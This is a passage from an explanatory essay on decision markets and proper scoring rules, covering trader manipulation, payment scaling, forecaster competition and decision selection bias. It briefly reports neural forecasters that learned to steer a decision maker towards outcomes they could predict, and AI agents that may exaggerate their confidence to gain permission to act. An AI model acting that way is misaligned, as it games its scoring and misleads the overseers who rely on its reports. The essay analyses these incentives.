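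She could get the same result by understating the better option. In Chen and colleagues' hiring example, the markets put the two developers at 60% and 80%, but a trader knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires the second developer, the trader earns nothing for what she knows about the first. So she pushes the second developer's price below 70%, the manager hires the weaker candidate, and the trader's bet against the stronger one is void.

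Chen and Kash point out that overpricing the worse option is the safer way to manipulate the decision. If another trader corrects the price and the minister adopts fines after all, the manipulator's bet on audits is void and she loses nothing. If she had instead sold fines below their true value, she would expect to lose money whenever he adopted them anyway.

### Why other traders leave the error in place

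In an ordinary market, when a trader pushes a price too high, others can profit by pushing it back down. Here the prices are now 80 cents for fines and 81 for audits. Suppose another trader who knows the true chances arrives before the close. If she lowers audits to 75 cents, the minister switches to fines and her bet is void, so she earns nothing for correcting the market and saving him from a mistake.

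Chen and Kash describe such a trader as indifferent to correcting the error. In this example, though, she can do slightly better by leaving the decision wrong. If she lowers the market price for audits only to just above 80 cents, audits stay in the lead, so her bet stands and she expects to earn about a twentieth of a cent.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no score removes the problem under the max rule. Suppose the market prices the best policy correctly, and the second-best is almost as good but priced far too low. A trader who corrects the second-best price honestly earns nothing, because the minister still adopts the best policy, but a trader who pushes it slightly above the best policy's price earns nearly the whole reward for correcting it. The closer the two policies' true values are, the less the trader loses by overshooting, so under any score that pays for corrections, lying will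 earn more than honesty in some cases.

The loss can be much larger than 5 points. If fines are correctly priced at 80 cents and audits are at 20, a trader profits from overpricing audits whenever their true chance is above 50%, the midpoint between the two prices. In the worst case, that chance is barely above 50%, so the minister gives up almost 30 points and the trader earns a fraction of a cent.

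### Limiting the damage

How much the minister can lose depends on how many shares the sponsor sells at each price. Under the score used so far, a trader who moves a price by a cent always buys the same number of shares. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader buys far more when the price is near $0 or $1. A trader who raises a neglected option's price from a very low level therefore buys many cheap shares on the way up, and the gains on these can cover the losses from a large overshoot.

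The table assumes that fines have an 80% chance and the market prices them correctly. It shows how low audits' true chance can be before a trader stops profiting from getting the minister to adopt them.

| Shares sold at each price | Audits start at 20 cents | Audits start at 1 cent | Audits start at 0.01 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Logarithmic rule | 50% | 27% | 15% |
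| Exponentially more at higher prices | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold keeps falling towards zero as the starting price does. A trader can therefore profit from replacing an almost certain success with an almost certain failure if the failing option's starting price was low enough, so the rule offers no worst-case guarantee. Hanson's market scoring rule limits how much the sponsor pays traders, but not the sponsor's losses from a bad decision.

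Othman and Sandholm proposed two families of pricing rules that reduce the damage without eliminating it. Both sell few shares at low prices and many at high ones, so a trader earns little by raising the price and pays heavily for raising it too far. If the number of shares grows exponentially with the price, the adopted policy's chance of success can fall short of the best policy's by only a fixed number of percentage points, which is 10 for the rule in the last row of the table. If the number grows as a power of the price, the shortfall is limited to a fixed proportion of the best policy's chance instead. With the eighth power, for example, the adopted policy always has at least 90% of the best policy's chance of success.

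These guarantees make the market worse at correcting low prices. Under the exponential rule in the table, a trader who corrects a small error at 80 cents earns about 400 times as much as one who corrects an equal error at 20 cents. Lowering the ceiling from 10 points to 5 raises that ratio to about 160,000. A minister using such a rule would get careful forecasts for policies traders already favoured, but almost no help finding a good policy they had overlooked.

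### Paying traders differently

The sponsor could avoid paying traders only for improving on the previous price by paying each of them the full score for her own report. A trader who expects to be last would then have the same incentives as the lone expert. But the payments would no longer cancel out, and traders would be paid even for repeating the current price. If the market already priced fines correctly at 80 cents, each trader who repeated that price would expect to earn 32 cents, so a thousand of them would cost the sponsor $320 and tell him nothing new. Chen and Kash suggest making such an offer only occasionally, perhaps to one random trader a day. This limits the cost, but it also means that traders less often have a reason to fix an error.

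A stricter design would stop anybody from profiting when the adopted policy fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a system must do this to get honest recommendations from several experts, whatever each of them knows. On an ordinary exchange, this rule would stop all trade, because every buyer of a share in the policy's success needs a seller, and the seller does better if the policy fails. The sponsor would have to sell all the shares, and anybody who thought the price was too high could only decline to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that such a system can't pay people in proportion to how much they change the decision maker's beliefs, although paying people this way is the main attraction of a prediction market.

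Making well-informed experts compete is more promising. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies AI systems that give conditional forecasts, and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. In the first example, suppose two forecasters both know that fines have a 50% chance and audits 25%. Neither gains from steering the minister towards audits, because the more predictable result raises both scores equally. If one reports 20% for fines, and the minister uses the more favourable forecast for each policy, he still adopts fines, and the forecaster who lied expects to lose about 0.10. Hudson proves that this method gives the weaker guarantee of honesty even with symmetric scores, and that no other symmetric method does.

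The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose instead that both know fines have an 80% chance, but one knows audits have a 75% chance while the other thinks they have 20%. The better-informed forecaster can beat its rival only if the minister adopts audits, so it has the same reason as the trader in the market to overstate their chance. In Hudson's experiments, which used a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, neural networks trained to compete kept getting more accurate, while networks trained without competition learned to steer the decision maker towards outcomes they could predict. Competition still worked in a version that gave the forecasters slightly different predictions, but both predictions came from the same network, and traders in a policy market differ much more.

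*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this kind of competition among the known ways around Othman and Sandholm's result. Another is to score forecasts on a substitute outcome that people can observe either before the decision or regardless of what the decision maker does. This works only if such an outcome exists and is closely related to the one he cares about.

### The last trader, and traders with something at stake

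Othman and Sandholm's market result concerns the last trader, or one who acts as if she were the last. An earlier trader has to guess the final prices. If she is sure that the market will reach the right prices whatever she does, she doesn't expect to influence the decision, and Chen and Kash show that an ordinary proper scoring rule then gives her no reason to lie. But somebody has to trade last, and anyone who knows the last trader's incentives has reason to doubt that the final prices will be right.

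Disagreement among traders can also move prices again after a manipulation. Chen and Kash give the example of a trader who believes 79% for fines, priced at 80 cents, and 74% for audits, priced at 81 cents. She has a reason to change at least one price, but if she trades last, she won't change it in the way the minister needs. Correcting both prices would lead him to choose fines and earn her 0.005 cents. She can earn about 50 times as much by correcting audits to 74 cents and pushing fines below that, so that he still adopts audits, the worse policy.

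The theorems also assume that traders don't care which policy the minister adopts. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops this assumption. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or at a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. The mayor can score the forecast wherever the ceremony is held, since the choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, but the forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

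Scoring rules are weak protection against such a motive. Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors if the reported chance of rain is at least 40%, and pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses 1 cent on average by reporting 40%. If the mayor multiplied the payments by a million, the lie would cost the forecaster only $10,000 on average. An AI company might lose billions of dollars from a pause, so a similar penalty wouldn't deter it from trying to move a price that governments followed.

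Boutilier's solution is to pay the expert extra when the decision goes against her interests, exactly enough to offset her loss. The decision maker would have to compensate the AI company for the entire cost of the pause. He would also have to know how much each expert stands to gain or lose. If he has only a rough idea, the method can limit how far the expert will misreport and how much the decision will suffer, but it can't guarantee honesty.

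Some blockchain-based organizations already face this problem. They adopt a proposal if their token trades at a higher price conditional on the proposal passing than on it failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the first price above the second without adding matching value. The suggested defences need human reviewers, so the market can't run entirely by itself.

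A forecast might also change how well a policy works after the minister has adopted it. If the market gives audits a low chance of success, companies may prepare for them less seriously. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when forecasts influence the outcomes they predict, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. For yes-or-no outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make this difference as small as one likes if the forecast's influence is limited, but no scoring rule can do so when there are more than two possible outcomes.

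Most markets on AI policy would be advisory, but a trader can profit from lying even if the minister rarely follows the price, as Othman and Sandholm's second example shows. Suppose he follows the market with some small probability and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between fines and audits. If the last trader honestly prices audits at 75 cents, she is paid only when the coin picks audits. Pricing them at 81 cents costs her 0.2 cents when the coin picks audits, but earns her about 15 cents whenever he follows the market. Lying is therefore profitable if he follows the market more than about 0.6% of the time.

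## Why honest forecasts require that every option might be chosen

The trader in Othman and Sandholm's market overprices audits because she earns nothing for an accurate forecast about a policy the minister rejects. If the minister sometimes adopted the second-ranked policy at random, any forecast might affect her earnings. Othman and Sandholm left open how to pay traders under such a rule, and remarked that a little randomness doesn't help by itself. Chen and Kash solved the problem for a single expert in 2011. Later that year, with two co-authors, they solved it for markets by paying traders more when the minister adopts a policy he was unlikely to choose.

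### Payments that keep one expert honest

Under the score that worked for a lone expert, someone who believes q and reports r expects a score of qr − r²/2. For each report r, the plot of this expected score against q is a straight line. The line touches the curve q²/2 at q = r and lies below it everywhere else, so an honest report gives the highest expected score.

With two policies, her belief is a pair of probabilities (q₁, q₂). The curve becomes a surface G, which gives an honest expert's expected payment for each belief, and each line becomes a flat sheet. Chen and Kash proved that a score is proper for a decision rule exactly when G is convex (it never bends downwards) and the sheet for each report r touches G at r without crossing it. The score is strictly proper if G also has no straight stretches, so that each sheet touches it at only one point.

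The decision rule affects how steeply the sheets tilt. Write D₁(r) for the chance that the minister adopts policy 1 after hearing r. As the expert's belief in policy 1 rises, her expected payment from a fixed report changes at the rate D₁(r) × (payment if it succeeds − payment if it fails). At r this has to match the slope of the surface in that direction, G₁(r), so

payment if it succeeds − payment if it fails = G₁(r) / D₁(r).

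The full theorem covers any number of policies and outcomes. When the minister adopts policy i and outcome o follows, the expert receives

Sᵢₒ(r) = G(r) − G′(r) · r + G′ᵢₒ(r) / Dᵢ(r),

where r is now the whole table of reported probabilities and G′ is the table of the surface's slopes.

If the rule gives every policy a positive chance, the minister never divides by zero, so any strictly convex surface gives him a strictly proper score. If D₁(r) is zero, the sheet can't tilt in the direction of policy 1, so the surface must be level in that direction at r. Chen and Kash showed that no strictly proper score exists if the expert can change her forecast for a policy that has no chance of adoption while leaving every policy's chance the same. The max rule has this flaw. So does a rule that tosses a coin between the best two of three policies, because the expert can raise her forecast for the worst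 one from 10% to 20% without changing any policy's chance.

A few rules without full support are exceptions to this result. Suppose the minister adopts each policy with a chance proportional to its reported probability of success. The minister then excludes a policy only if the expert says it cannot succeed, and Chen and Kash give a strictly proper score for this rule. But Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) proved in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that such exceptions are of little use, because arbitrarily close to any forecast that excludes a policy there must be another that excludes none.

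### A market that pays traders to spoil it

A score that keeps one expert honest can still fail in a market, even when the minister randomizes. Chen and Kash demonstrate this with the proportional rule. Their score for it pays

success: 2(r₁ + r₂) − (r₁² + r₂²); failure: −(r₁² + r₂²).

Suppose the market prices fines at 80 cents and audits at 70, and the last trader knows that both prices are right. She would earn nothing by leaving them alone, so she moves both to 75 cents. The prices still add up to 1.50, but the sum of their squares falls from 1.130 to 1.125. Her score therefore beats the previous one by half a cent, whichever policy the minister adopts and whether or not it succeeds. She makes a riskless profit, but the prices no longer show which policy is better, which is what the minister wanted to know.

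Chen and Kash show that under this rule and score, a last trader who agrees with the prices always moves both to their average. A trader who knows the original prices then has no reason to restore them.

A lone expert scored the same way would report 80% and 70%. If she reported 75% for both, the minister would no longer lean towards the better policy, and the chance of success would fall from 75.3% to 75%. She would lose a cent on average from that fall, twice what she would gain from the smaller squares. The trader avoids this loss because she receives the new score minus the old one, and the lower chance of success reduces both equally.

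### Dividing by the chance of adoption

In their 2011 paper on markets, Chen and colleagues start with an ordinary strictly proper score s for each policy. Suppose a trader moves the price of policy a from p to r. If the minister adopts a, she receives

[s(r) − s(p)] / dₐ,

where dₐ is the chance he gave that policy after seeing the final prices. Her bets on the other policies are void.

To see why this works, consider her expected profit. For each policy, it is the chance of adoption, dₐ, times the average payment if the minister adopts it. The payment contains 1/dₐ, so the two cancel, leaving

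the sum over all policies of the expected value of s(r) − s(p).

This is the profit she would expect from separate prediction markets on each policy, all certain to pay out. She can still influence the minister's choice, but doing so no longer changes her expected profit. Since s is strictly proper, she does best by setting each price to match her beliefs.

In Othman and Sandholm's second example, fines have an 80% chance of success and the market prices them correctly, while audits have a 75% chance and trade at 20 cents. Suppose the minister adopts the higher-priced policy 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The table compares an honest last trader with one who overprices audits.

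| | Audits moved to 75 cents | Audits moved to 81 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minister adopts audits | 5% | 95% |
| Average profit if he does, before scaling | 15.1 cents | 14.9 cents |
| Expected profit without scaling | 0.8 cents | 14.2 cents |
| Multiplier on payments for audits | 20 | 1.05 |
| Expected profit with scaling | 15.1 cents | 14.9 cents |

Without scaling, the trader earns almost 20 times as much by lying as by being honest, which explains Othman and Sandholm's remark. With a 5% chance of adoption, she collects her reward for honesty only 5% of the time. For her to earn more by being honest without scaling, the minister would have to give the lower-priced policy a chance of almost 50%, which would mean practically ignoring the market.

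Scaling also gives later traders a reason to correct mistakes. If someone has left the audit price at 81 cents, the next trader expects to earn about 0.2 cents by moving it back to 75, whereas under the max rule she would earn nothing.

Chen and colleagues compare the minister to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that he favours some questions, they will neglect the rest. He can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score on the marked question by its chance. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

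The minister doesn't have to announce his exact rule in advance. He can look at the final prices, choose any probabilities above zero, and scale the payments to match, as long as traders trust that he will. The scaling is necessary because, as Chen and colleagues proved, payments in any strictly proper decision market with a smooth score must vary inversely with the chance of adoption.

### Why no option can be left out

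The proof that a strictly proper market needs full support extends the earlier argument about two experts who disagree only about audits. If the minister gives audits no chance at some final prices, two such traders expect the same profit from any given report. The same report is then best for both, and because their beliefs about audits differ, it must misstate what at least one of them believes.

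The argument treats the final prices as given because someone else may set them in a market. A lone expert always sets them herself, so the narrow exceptions apply to her but not to a market.

Like the guarantee for ordinary scoring rules, this one covers each trade separately. It doesn't ensure that the final prices will contain everything the traders know. In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues point out that existing results on how prediction markets pool information carry over if what traders know about one policy is irrelevant to the others, but they leave the remaining cases open. Someone who knows how dangerous AI systems are knows something relevant to every policy for controlling them, so markets on AI policy would be among the open cases.

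Simulations provide some evidence. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) gave separate pieces of information to software agents facing a repeated choice, and judged their forecasts with strictly proper decision scores. The agents learned the task from these scores. However, they could practise on the same kind of decision many times, which traders in a market on a pause in AI development could not.

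### What the randomness costs

The direct drawback is that the minister sometimes adopts a policy he knows is worse. If he adopts audits 5% of the time when fines would be better, the overall chance of success falls from 80% to 79.75%. If audits had only a 5% chance of success, it would fall to 76.25%. He can reduce this harm by making the worse policy less likely to be chosen, but the payments then grow. The next table shows what happens to the honest trader who moves the price of audits from 20 to 75 cents, and the most the sponsor could lose on audits.

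| Chance of adopting audits | Multiplier | Her gain if audits succeed | Her loss if audits fail | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $0.58 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| 5% | 20 | $5.78 | $5.23 | $6.40 |
| 1% | 100 | $28.88 | $26.13 | $32 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $2,887.50 | $2,612.50 | $3,200 |

Her expected profit is 15.1 cents in every row, but both sides' possible losses grow without limit as the chance of adoption approaches zero. Chen and colleagues proved that losses grow this way in every strictly proper decision market with a smooth score, so a sponsor with a fixed budget can't get arbitrarily close to the max rule.

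They also worked out the best a sponsor can do with his budget. For each policy, he takes the largest payment he might owe before scaling and divides it by his budget. The result is the smallest chance he can give that policy. He then gives the remaining probability to the policy he prefers. Suppose he multiplies the payments in the example by a thousand to attract serious traders. He could owe $289 on audits before scaling, so with a budget of $10,000 he has to give audits at least a 2.9% chance. With $100,000, he could reduce that to 0.29%. If the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, he can't afford the market.

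The guarantee of honesty also depends heavily on traders being risk-neutral. With payments a thousand times larger and a 5% chance of an audit, honesty earns $1.80 more on average than pricing the contracts at 81 cents. But an honest trader has a 1.25% chance of losing $5,225, while a dishonest one can lose at most $324. Many people would give up $1.80 to avoid that risk. Risk aversion mostly makes people trade less in an ordinary prediction market, but here it can give them a reason to steer the decision towards the policy they have bet on.

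Traders also have to believe that the minister will follow the draw. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager could credibly promise to occasionally hire the slower of two developers. In the example, suppose traders think there is a 1% chance that the minister will ignore a draw that goes against the favourite, while still scaling payments by the announced chances. The last trader then does better by pricing audits just above 80 cents than by being honest. Such a small doubt is enough because the two policies are almost equally good. If the trader had to misstate the price by more to change the ranking, it would take more doubt to make lying worthwhile.

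The minister has a reason to break his promise, because once he has honest forecasts, he would like to adopt the best policy every time. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a decision maker designs a rule for approving something based on an expert's scored report. The rule that serves the decision maker best destroys the expert's incentive to be honest. In a decision market, too, somebody has to hold the minister to a rule he would prefer to abandon.

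Scaling makes traders indifferent to the decision only if their payments are all they care about. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* applies this to AI agents that report how confident they are and receive permission to act if their confidence is high enough. The overseer scores every report, so no forecast goes untested, but the agent may still exaggerate because it gets a reward for the task only with permission. Dividing the score by a probability would not remove that motive, or an AI company's motive to prevent a pause.

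### Contracts that pay more than a dollar

Most traders are used to buying contracts rather than being scored. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed contracts that give traders the same expected profit as the scaled scores. A contract on the success of audits pays $1 divided by the chance of adoption if the minister adopts audits and they succeed, and nothing otherwise. No bets are voided, so a trader who buys contracts on a policy the minister rejects loses her money.

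If audits have a 5% chance of adoption, each contract pays $20 if they are adopted and succeed. A buyer who thinks adopted audits have a 75% chance of success expects 0.05 × 0.75 × $20, or 75 cents, per contract, so she will pay up to 75 cents, as she would in a conditional market with refunds. To move the price from 20 to 75 cents, she buys 0.55 of a contract for 26 cents. The table compares her results with those in the scored market.

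| What happens | Chance | Scaled scores | Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister adopts fines | 95% | $0 | −$0.26 |
| He adopts audits, and they succeed | 3.75% | +$5.78 | +$10.74 |
| He adopts audits, and they fail | 1.25% | −$5.23 | −$0.26 |
| Average | | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |

A buyer can't lose more than she paid, so the exchange never has to collect more money from her later, but the sponsor takes on more risk. Suppose somebody buys a thousand contracts on the success of audits and a thousand on their failure. Each pair costs $1, so she pays $1,000, and the price doesn't move because she has bet equally on both outcomes. If the minister adopts audits, the sponsor owes her $20,000. She has in effect bet only on whether the minister's draw selects audits. Because she can buy as many pairs as she likes, no reserve the sponsor sets aside in advance is certain to be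 enough.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two remedies. The sponsor could buy contracts from traders instead of selling them, which fixes his largest possible loss in advance but leaves the traders with debts they might have to pay. Or he could have outside insurers take over the risk from the lottery, though Wang and Pfeiffer acknowledge that insurers might charge for this. Insurance would also let him give bad policies a smaller chance of being chosen. When they wrote, no decision market experiment had compared contracts with scores, but an earlier laboratory study they cite had found that the two performed similarly in ordinary prediction markets.

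### Asking only for a recommendation

A minister who refuses to choose at random can still get honest advice if he asks only which option is best, rather than for a forecast of each. Chen and colleagues (2014) describe a company deciding between solar and wind energy, which could offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask her which to build. She would then want the more profitable project, and the company could follow her advice every time.

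They proved that a single expert can be given the right incentives in this way if and only if the decision maker's preferences can be represented by a convex function of the probabilities of the outcomes. Anyone who maximizes expected value meets this condition, but someone who would rather toss a coin between two policies than adopt either one, perhaps because he thinks it fairer, does not. The expert never expects a higher payment from the coin toss than from whichever policy would pay her more, so he can't pay her in a way that makes her strictly prefer to recommend the toss.

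Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a decision maker who wants an honest recommendation can't also pay the expert for predicting which outcome will follow. Suppose the best policy could lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad policy is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under a quadratic scoring rule, an expert who forecasts honestly expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best policy and 1 for recommending the bad one.

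Their method does allow for a decision maker with private information. Suppose an AI lab has secret test results for a new model. The expert can recommend releasing it if the results are good and delaying it if they are bad. She then buys two kinds of share in the project's success, one that pays only if the results are good and one that pays only if they are bad. Her purchases show how well she expects each recommendation to turn out. The lab can also pay her for predicting the test results, because her advice can't change them. It would have to show her the results when it pays her, but not before.

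If the minister also wants a detailed forecast, he could hire two people. The first recommends a policy and receives shares in its success. The second has no say in the choice and earns an ordinary proper score for predicting the results of the recommended policy. Both have a reason to be honest, even if they know different things. But the minister learns nothing reliable about the policies he rejects, and the arrangement doesn't combine what the two people know.

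### Scoring forecasters against each other

Competition between well-informed forecasters is another way to get honest forecasts without giving every option a chance of being chosen. In Hudson's scheme, a forecaster can profit only by being more accurate than its rivals about the policy the minister adopts.

The minister can still settle disagreements by using the most favourable forecast for each policy. Hudson shows that with two forecasters the minister can average their forecasts instead, provided the minister's preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-value maximizers meet. With three or more, averaging can fail. If all the others understate how well the best policy would do, one honest forecaster may be unable to raise the average enough for the minister to choose it, although several acting together could.

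Forecasts for rejected policies are less reliable, but competition between forecasters limits how wrong they can be. Suppose two forecasters know that fines have an 80% chance of success and audits 75%. If one reports 10% for audits, the other can report 81%, which leads the minister to adopt audits, and win because 81% is much closer to the truth. A report of 72% would be safe, because a rival would have to overstate the chance for audits by more than 5 points to get them adopted, and would then be less accurate. The closer a rejected policy is to being the best, the more accurate its forecast has to be.

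Hudson found a rule that rewards honesty about every policy without any randomness. The minister adopts a policy on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise adopts the best policy. When all the forecasters know the true probabilities, they have to agree on everything, so he adopts the best policy. But if a forecaster makes even a tiny error, the minister can end up adopting a policy only because the forecasts for it differ.

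Hudson objects that if every option must have some chance of being chosen, a person may be unable to commit to a sufficiently bad one, and may not know exactly what probability he gave each. A more practical version uses competing forecasters and lets the minister randomize only among the policies he would be willing to adopt if he knew the truth. He might usually adopt fines and sometimes audits, but never a policy with a 5% chance of success. Under some conditions on how his probabilities respond to the forecasts, the forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about both fines and audits, and he doesn't have to scale their payments.

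This relaxes the requirement that every option might be chosen. Like Hudson's main result, however, it is proved only for forecasters who share the same information. Copies of one AI model might meet that condition, but traders generally don't.

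## Whether letting the market decide removes the bias

If market prices alone determine which policy a government adopts, a near-miss or a secret intelligence report can affect the decision only by moving those prices. Hanson has long argued that a market with this power would therefore largely avoid the confounding that distorts an advisory market. His critics reply that a binding market creates its own selection bias, because each trader knows that her bets will stand only if other traders turn out to favour the policy.

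### Price, then news, then decision

Hanson calls the problem "decision selection bias". On Overcoming Bias, he traces it to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information may arrive, and the decision maker then uses that information to choose. Traders who foresee this will price each option for the circumstances in which the decision maker would choose it.

His usual example is a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he plots the stock's value after a dismissal against its value if the executive stays. Traders know only that the actual pair of values lies inside an oval on this chart, while the board knows the exact point and acts on it. Three equally likely cases with invented numbers are enough to show the effect.

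| | Share price after a dismissal | Share price if the executive stays | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $60 | $30 | Dismisses |
| Case 2 | $60 | $50 | Dismisses |
| Case 3 | $60 | $85 | Keeps |
| Average | $60 | $55 | |

Given what the traders know, dismissing the executive is better by $5. But the board keeps the executive only in case 3, so the stock trades at $85 conditional on keeping and $60 conditional on dismissal. A shareholder who compared the two prices would want to keep the executive.

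Hanson built his example as a worst case. He also drew many other ovals and found that the conditional prices rarely ranked the options wrongly. Simple mathematics supports him. If the two values follow bell curves of equal width, a board that always picks the better option never produces a reversal. A reversal requires one option to be less predictable than the other, as keeping the executive is in the table. That may well be true of AI policy, since the results of building ever more capable systems are arguably harder to predict than those of a pause.

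The ovals are weak evidence about how often real policies suffer from the problem, though. The board in the model knows exactly how each choice would turn out. Hanson admits this is more than anybody could plausibly know, but defends the model because it allows calculations. In the earlier pause example, governments reacted to signs of danger rather than to exact knowledge of outcomes, and the ranking did reverse. The ovals also leave out proposals designed to exploit the bias.

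### Insiders, deadlines and the option to wait

Hanson's first remedy is to get the decision maker's information into the price, by publishing it or by letting people who have it trade. If the AI lab in the earlier example halts its project exactly when its secret test results are bad, outsiders price a serious incident at 20.7 cents given a halt and 2.6 cents given none, so a halt looks harmful. If staff who have seen bad results trade first, the correct price stays at 20.7 cents given a halt but rises to 34 cents given none, so a halt rightly looks helpful.

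However, traders would bet little money at the 34-cent price. Once they know the results are bad, they also know the lab will halt, so any bet on what happens without a halt will be void. Sharing all the decision maker's information removes the bias, but if that information settles the decision, traders gain nothing by pricing the rejected option.

Staff may also want to move the price for their own benefit, for example because they own shares in the lab. *Conditional Markets*, Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, models traders who have private information about an asset, a private wish to push its price, or both. If other traders know how strongly a group wants to push the price, or know that the group has no useful information, they allow for this and the price is unaffected. Accuracy suffers when a group has both information and a hidden motive, as lab staff might. Hanson would still rather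 let such a group trade than ban it, as long as everyone can see its total purchases and sales.

The second remedy is for the decision maker to announce the decision shortly before making it, so that traders don't have to worry about what she might learn in the meantime. Hanson would measure prices over a short, known period, and pay more for information just before that period so that traders don't hold news back. This deals with future news, but not with secrets the decision maker already has.

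A government could adopt a pause at any time over many years. For such cases, Hanson proposes a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the earlier example with 20,000 worlds, a government that paused today, before anyone knew how dangerous AI would be, would face a 9.6% risk of catastrophe. If it waited and then behaved as governments in the example do, the risk would be 12.7%. A minister needs to compare these two risks, and a market held today on "pause now" and "wait" could estimate them if she had no secrets and no unusual reason for pausing. But a pause in any one quarter is unlikely, so traders would gain little from pricing "pause now" accurately.

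The third remedy is to let the market decide. If the decision follows the prices automatically, it can't depend on information that the prices don't reflect, and Hanson considers that dependence the only source of the bias.

### The scanned coin

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected to this in 2025 with a thought experiment about a bent coin. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is either 20% or 60%, and a trader thinks the two are equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to her if somebody simply flips the coin.

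Now suppose that after she pays, a scanner measures the coin exactly. Her bet stands only if the chance of heads is above 50%, and otherwise she gets her money back. She can't lose money on the bad coin, because the bet is then void, so she should pay up to 60 cents. If she pays 55, half the time she gets a refund and half the time she has a contract worth 60, for an expected profit of 2.5 cents. (Dynomight's own formula would value the contract at 55 cents, because it counts the refund as 50 cents whatever the buyer paid. The conclusion doesn't depend on this slip.)

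Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market, so the bet stands only if the market price closes above 50 cents. If other traders know something about the coin, a high closing price is evidence that the coin is the good one. The table shows what a trader should pay early on if her purchase is too small to affect the closing price.

| Chance that the market closes on the correct side of 50 cents | Her break-even price |
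|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 40 cents |
| 60% | 44 cents |
| 80% | 52 cents |
| 100% (as good as the scanner) | 60 cents |

The bias is largest when the market is best at telling the coins apart. So letting the market decide doesn't make early prices estimates of causal effects, even when no outside event influences the decision. Other traders' knowledge still arrives as new information between an early trader's purchase and the decision, as in Hanson's three steps.

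His argument can still hold for the final price. Suppose the closing price reflects everything the traders know and alone determines the choice. Then nobody learns anything new about the coin from the fact that the market chose it, so the conditional price equals the causal probability. Dynomight's thought experiment doesn't refute this, but it shows that the argument depends on how well the final price pools information and on nobody acting on earlier prices.

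### Who pushes the price over the line

Several LessWrong users defended decision markets by arguing that somebody has to make the purchase that triggers the choice. A trader who thinks the coin has a 40% chance of heads can sensibly buy its contract at 45 cents, because the bet will stand only if better-informed people later raise the price. But if she accidentally pushes the price to 51 cents herself five minutes before the close, she should sell, because she has no reason to think that anyone has found good news about the coin. On this view, nobody should make an option the leader unless she believes it deserves to be, so the market will choose correctly even if the prices of unlikely options are far too high.

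One of the defenders illustrated this with a cancer treatment that is usually a terrible idea, amputating the patient's left leg. To put numbers on the example, suppose there is a 1% chance that scans will show amputation would succeed 90% of the time. If they don't, it would succeed 20% of the time. The standard treatment has a 60% chance of success whatever the scans show. Without the scans, amputation has a 20.7% chance of success.

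If the hospital might close the market at any moment, before or after the scans, and adopt the higher-priced treatment, the price of amputation should stay just below 60 cents. A buyer at 59 cents nearly always gets a refund, and makes money if the scans show that amputation is better. A buyer at 61 cents might cause the amputation by making it the higher-priced treatment. The prices rank the treatments correctly but make amputation look almost as good as the standard treatment, when it is nearly 40 points worse. When two options are almost equally good, uncertainty about the closing time can even reverse the ranking, as Hanson accepts on Overcoming Bias for one imaginary market in two coins.

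Othman and Sandholm's result about the last trader also counts against the defence. If the last trader thinks the coin contract is worth 40 cents and it already trades at that price, pushing it to 51 cents would lose her 0.6 cents on average under the quadratic score. But if it trades at 20 cents, pushing it to 51 earns her 1.4 cents on average, while stopping at 40 earns her nothing, so she makes the coin the choice even though she thinks it should lose. Dynomight therefore conceded too much in the discussion by saying that a trader who knows she will be last has a reason to bid honestly.

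Another defender described a balance between traders who buy an uncertain option cheaply, relying on others to find out whether it is any good, and traders who investigate it themselves. If too few investigate, relying on others becomes risky and investigating becomes more profitable, so more traders should investigate. Dynomight replied that traders start with different beliefs, and that each should expect the market's closing price to reflect information she doesn't have. Neither worked out what final prices would result. The defender's argument also assumes that traders can afford to investigate. That is reasonable for a coin, but finding out whether a pause would prevent a catastrophe could take years, and a trader might never recover the cost.

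### What no payout formula can recover

Dynomight also argued that changing the payments can't fix the early prices. The argument covers any payout based on what a trader pays, the final price and the result, as long as she gets her money back whenever the final price is below some threshold.

Suppose two traders agree that the coin market has a 50% chance of closing above the threshold, and that the coin will land heads 60% of the time if it does. They disagree about the other half of the cases, where one thinks the coin would have a 20% chance of heads and the other thinks 40%. Their overall estimates are therefore 40% and 50%. But both traders get refunds in all the cases they disagree about, so they expect the same profit from any bet under any formula and will pay the same price. The price can't show which overall estimate is right.

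The first version of Dynomight's proof required the two traders to agree only on the average result when bets stand. After a reader found this gap, Dynomight corrected the proof to require that they agree on the full range of final prices and results. The argument then works for the same reason as the earlier theorems about decision rules without full support, which is that no payment can depend on a result that nobody sees. It doesn't cover a market that sometimes adopts an option despite its low price.

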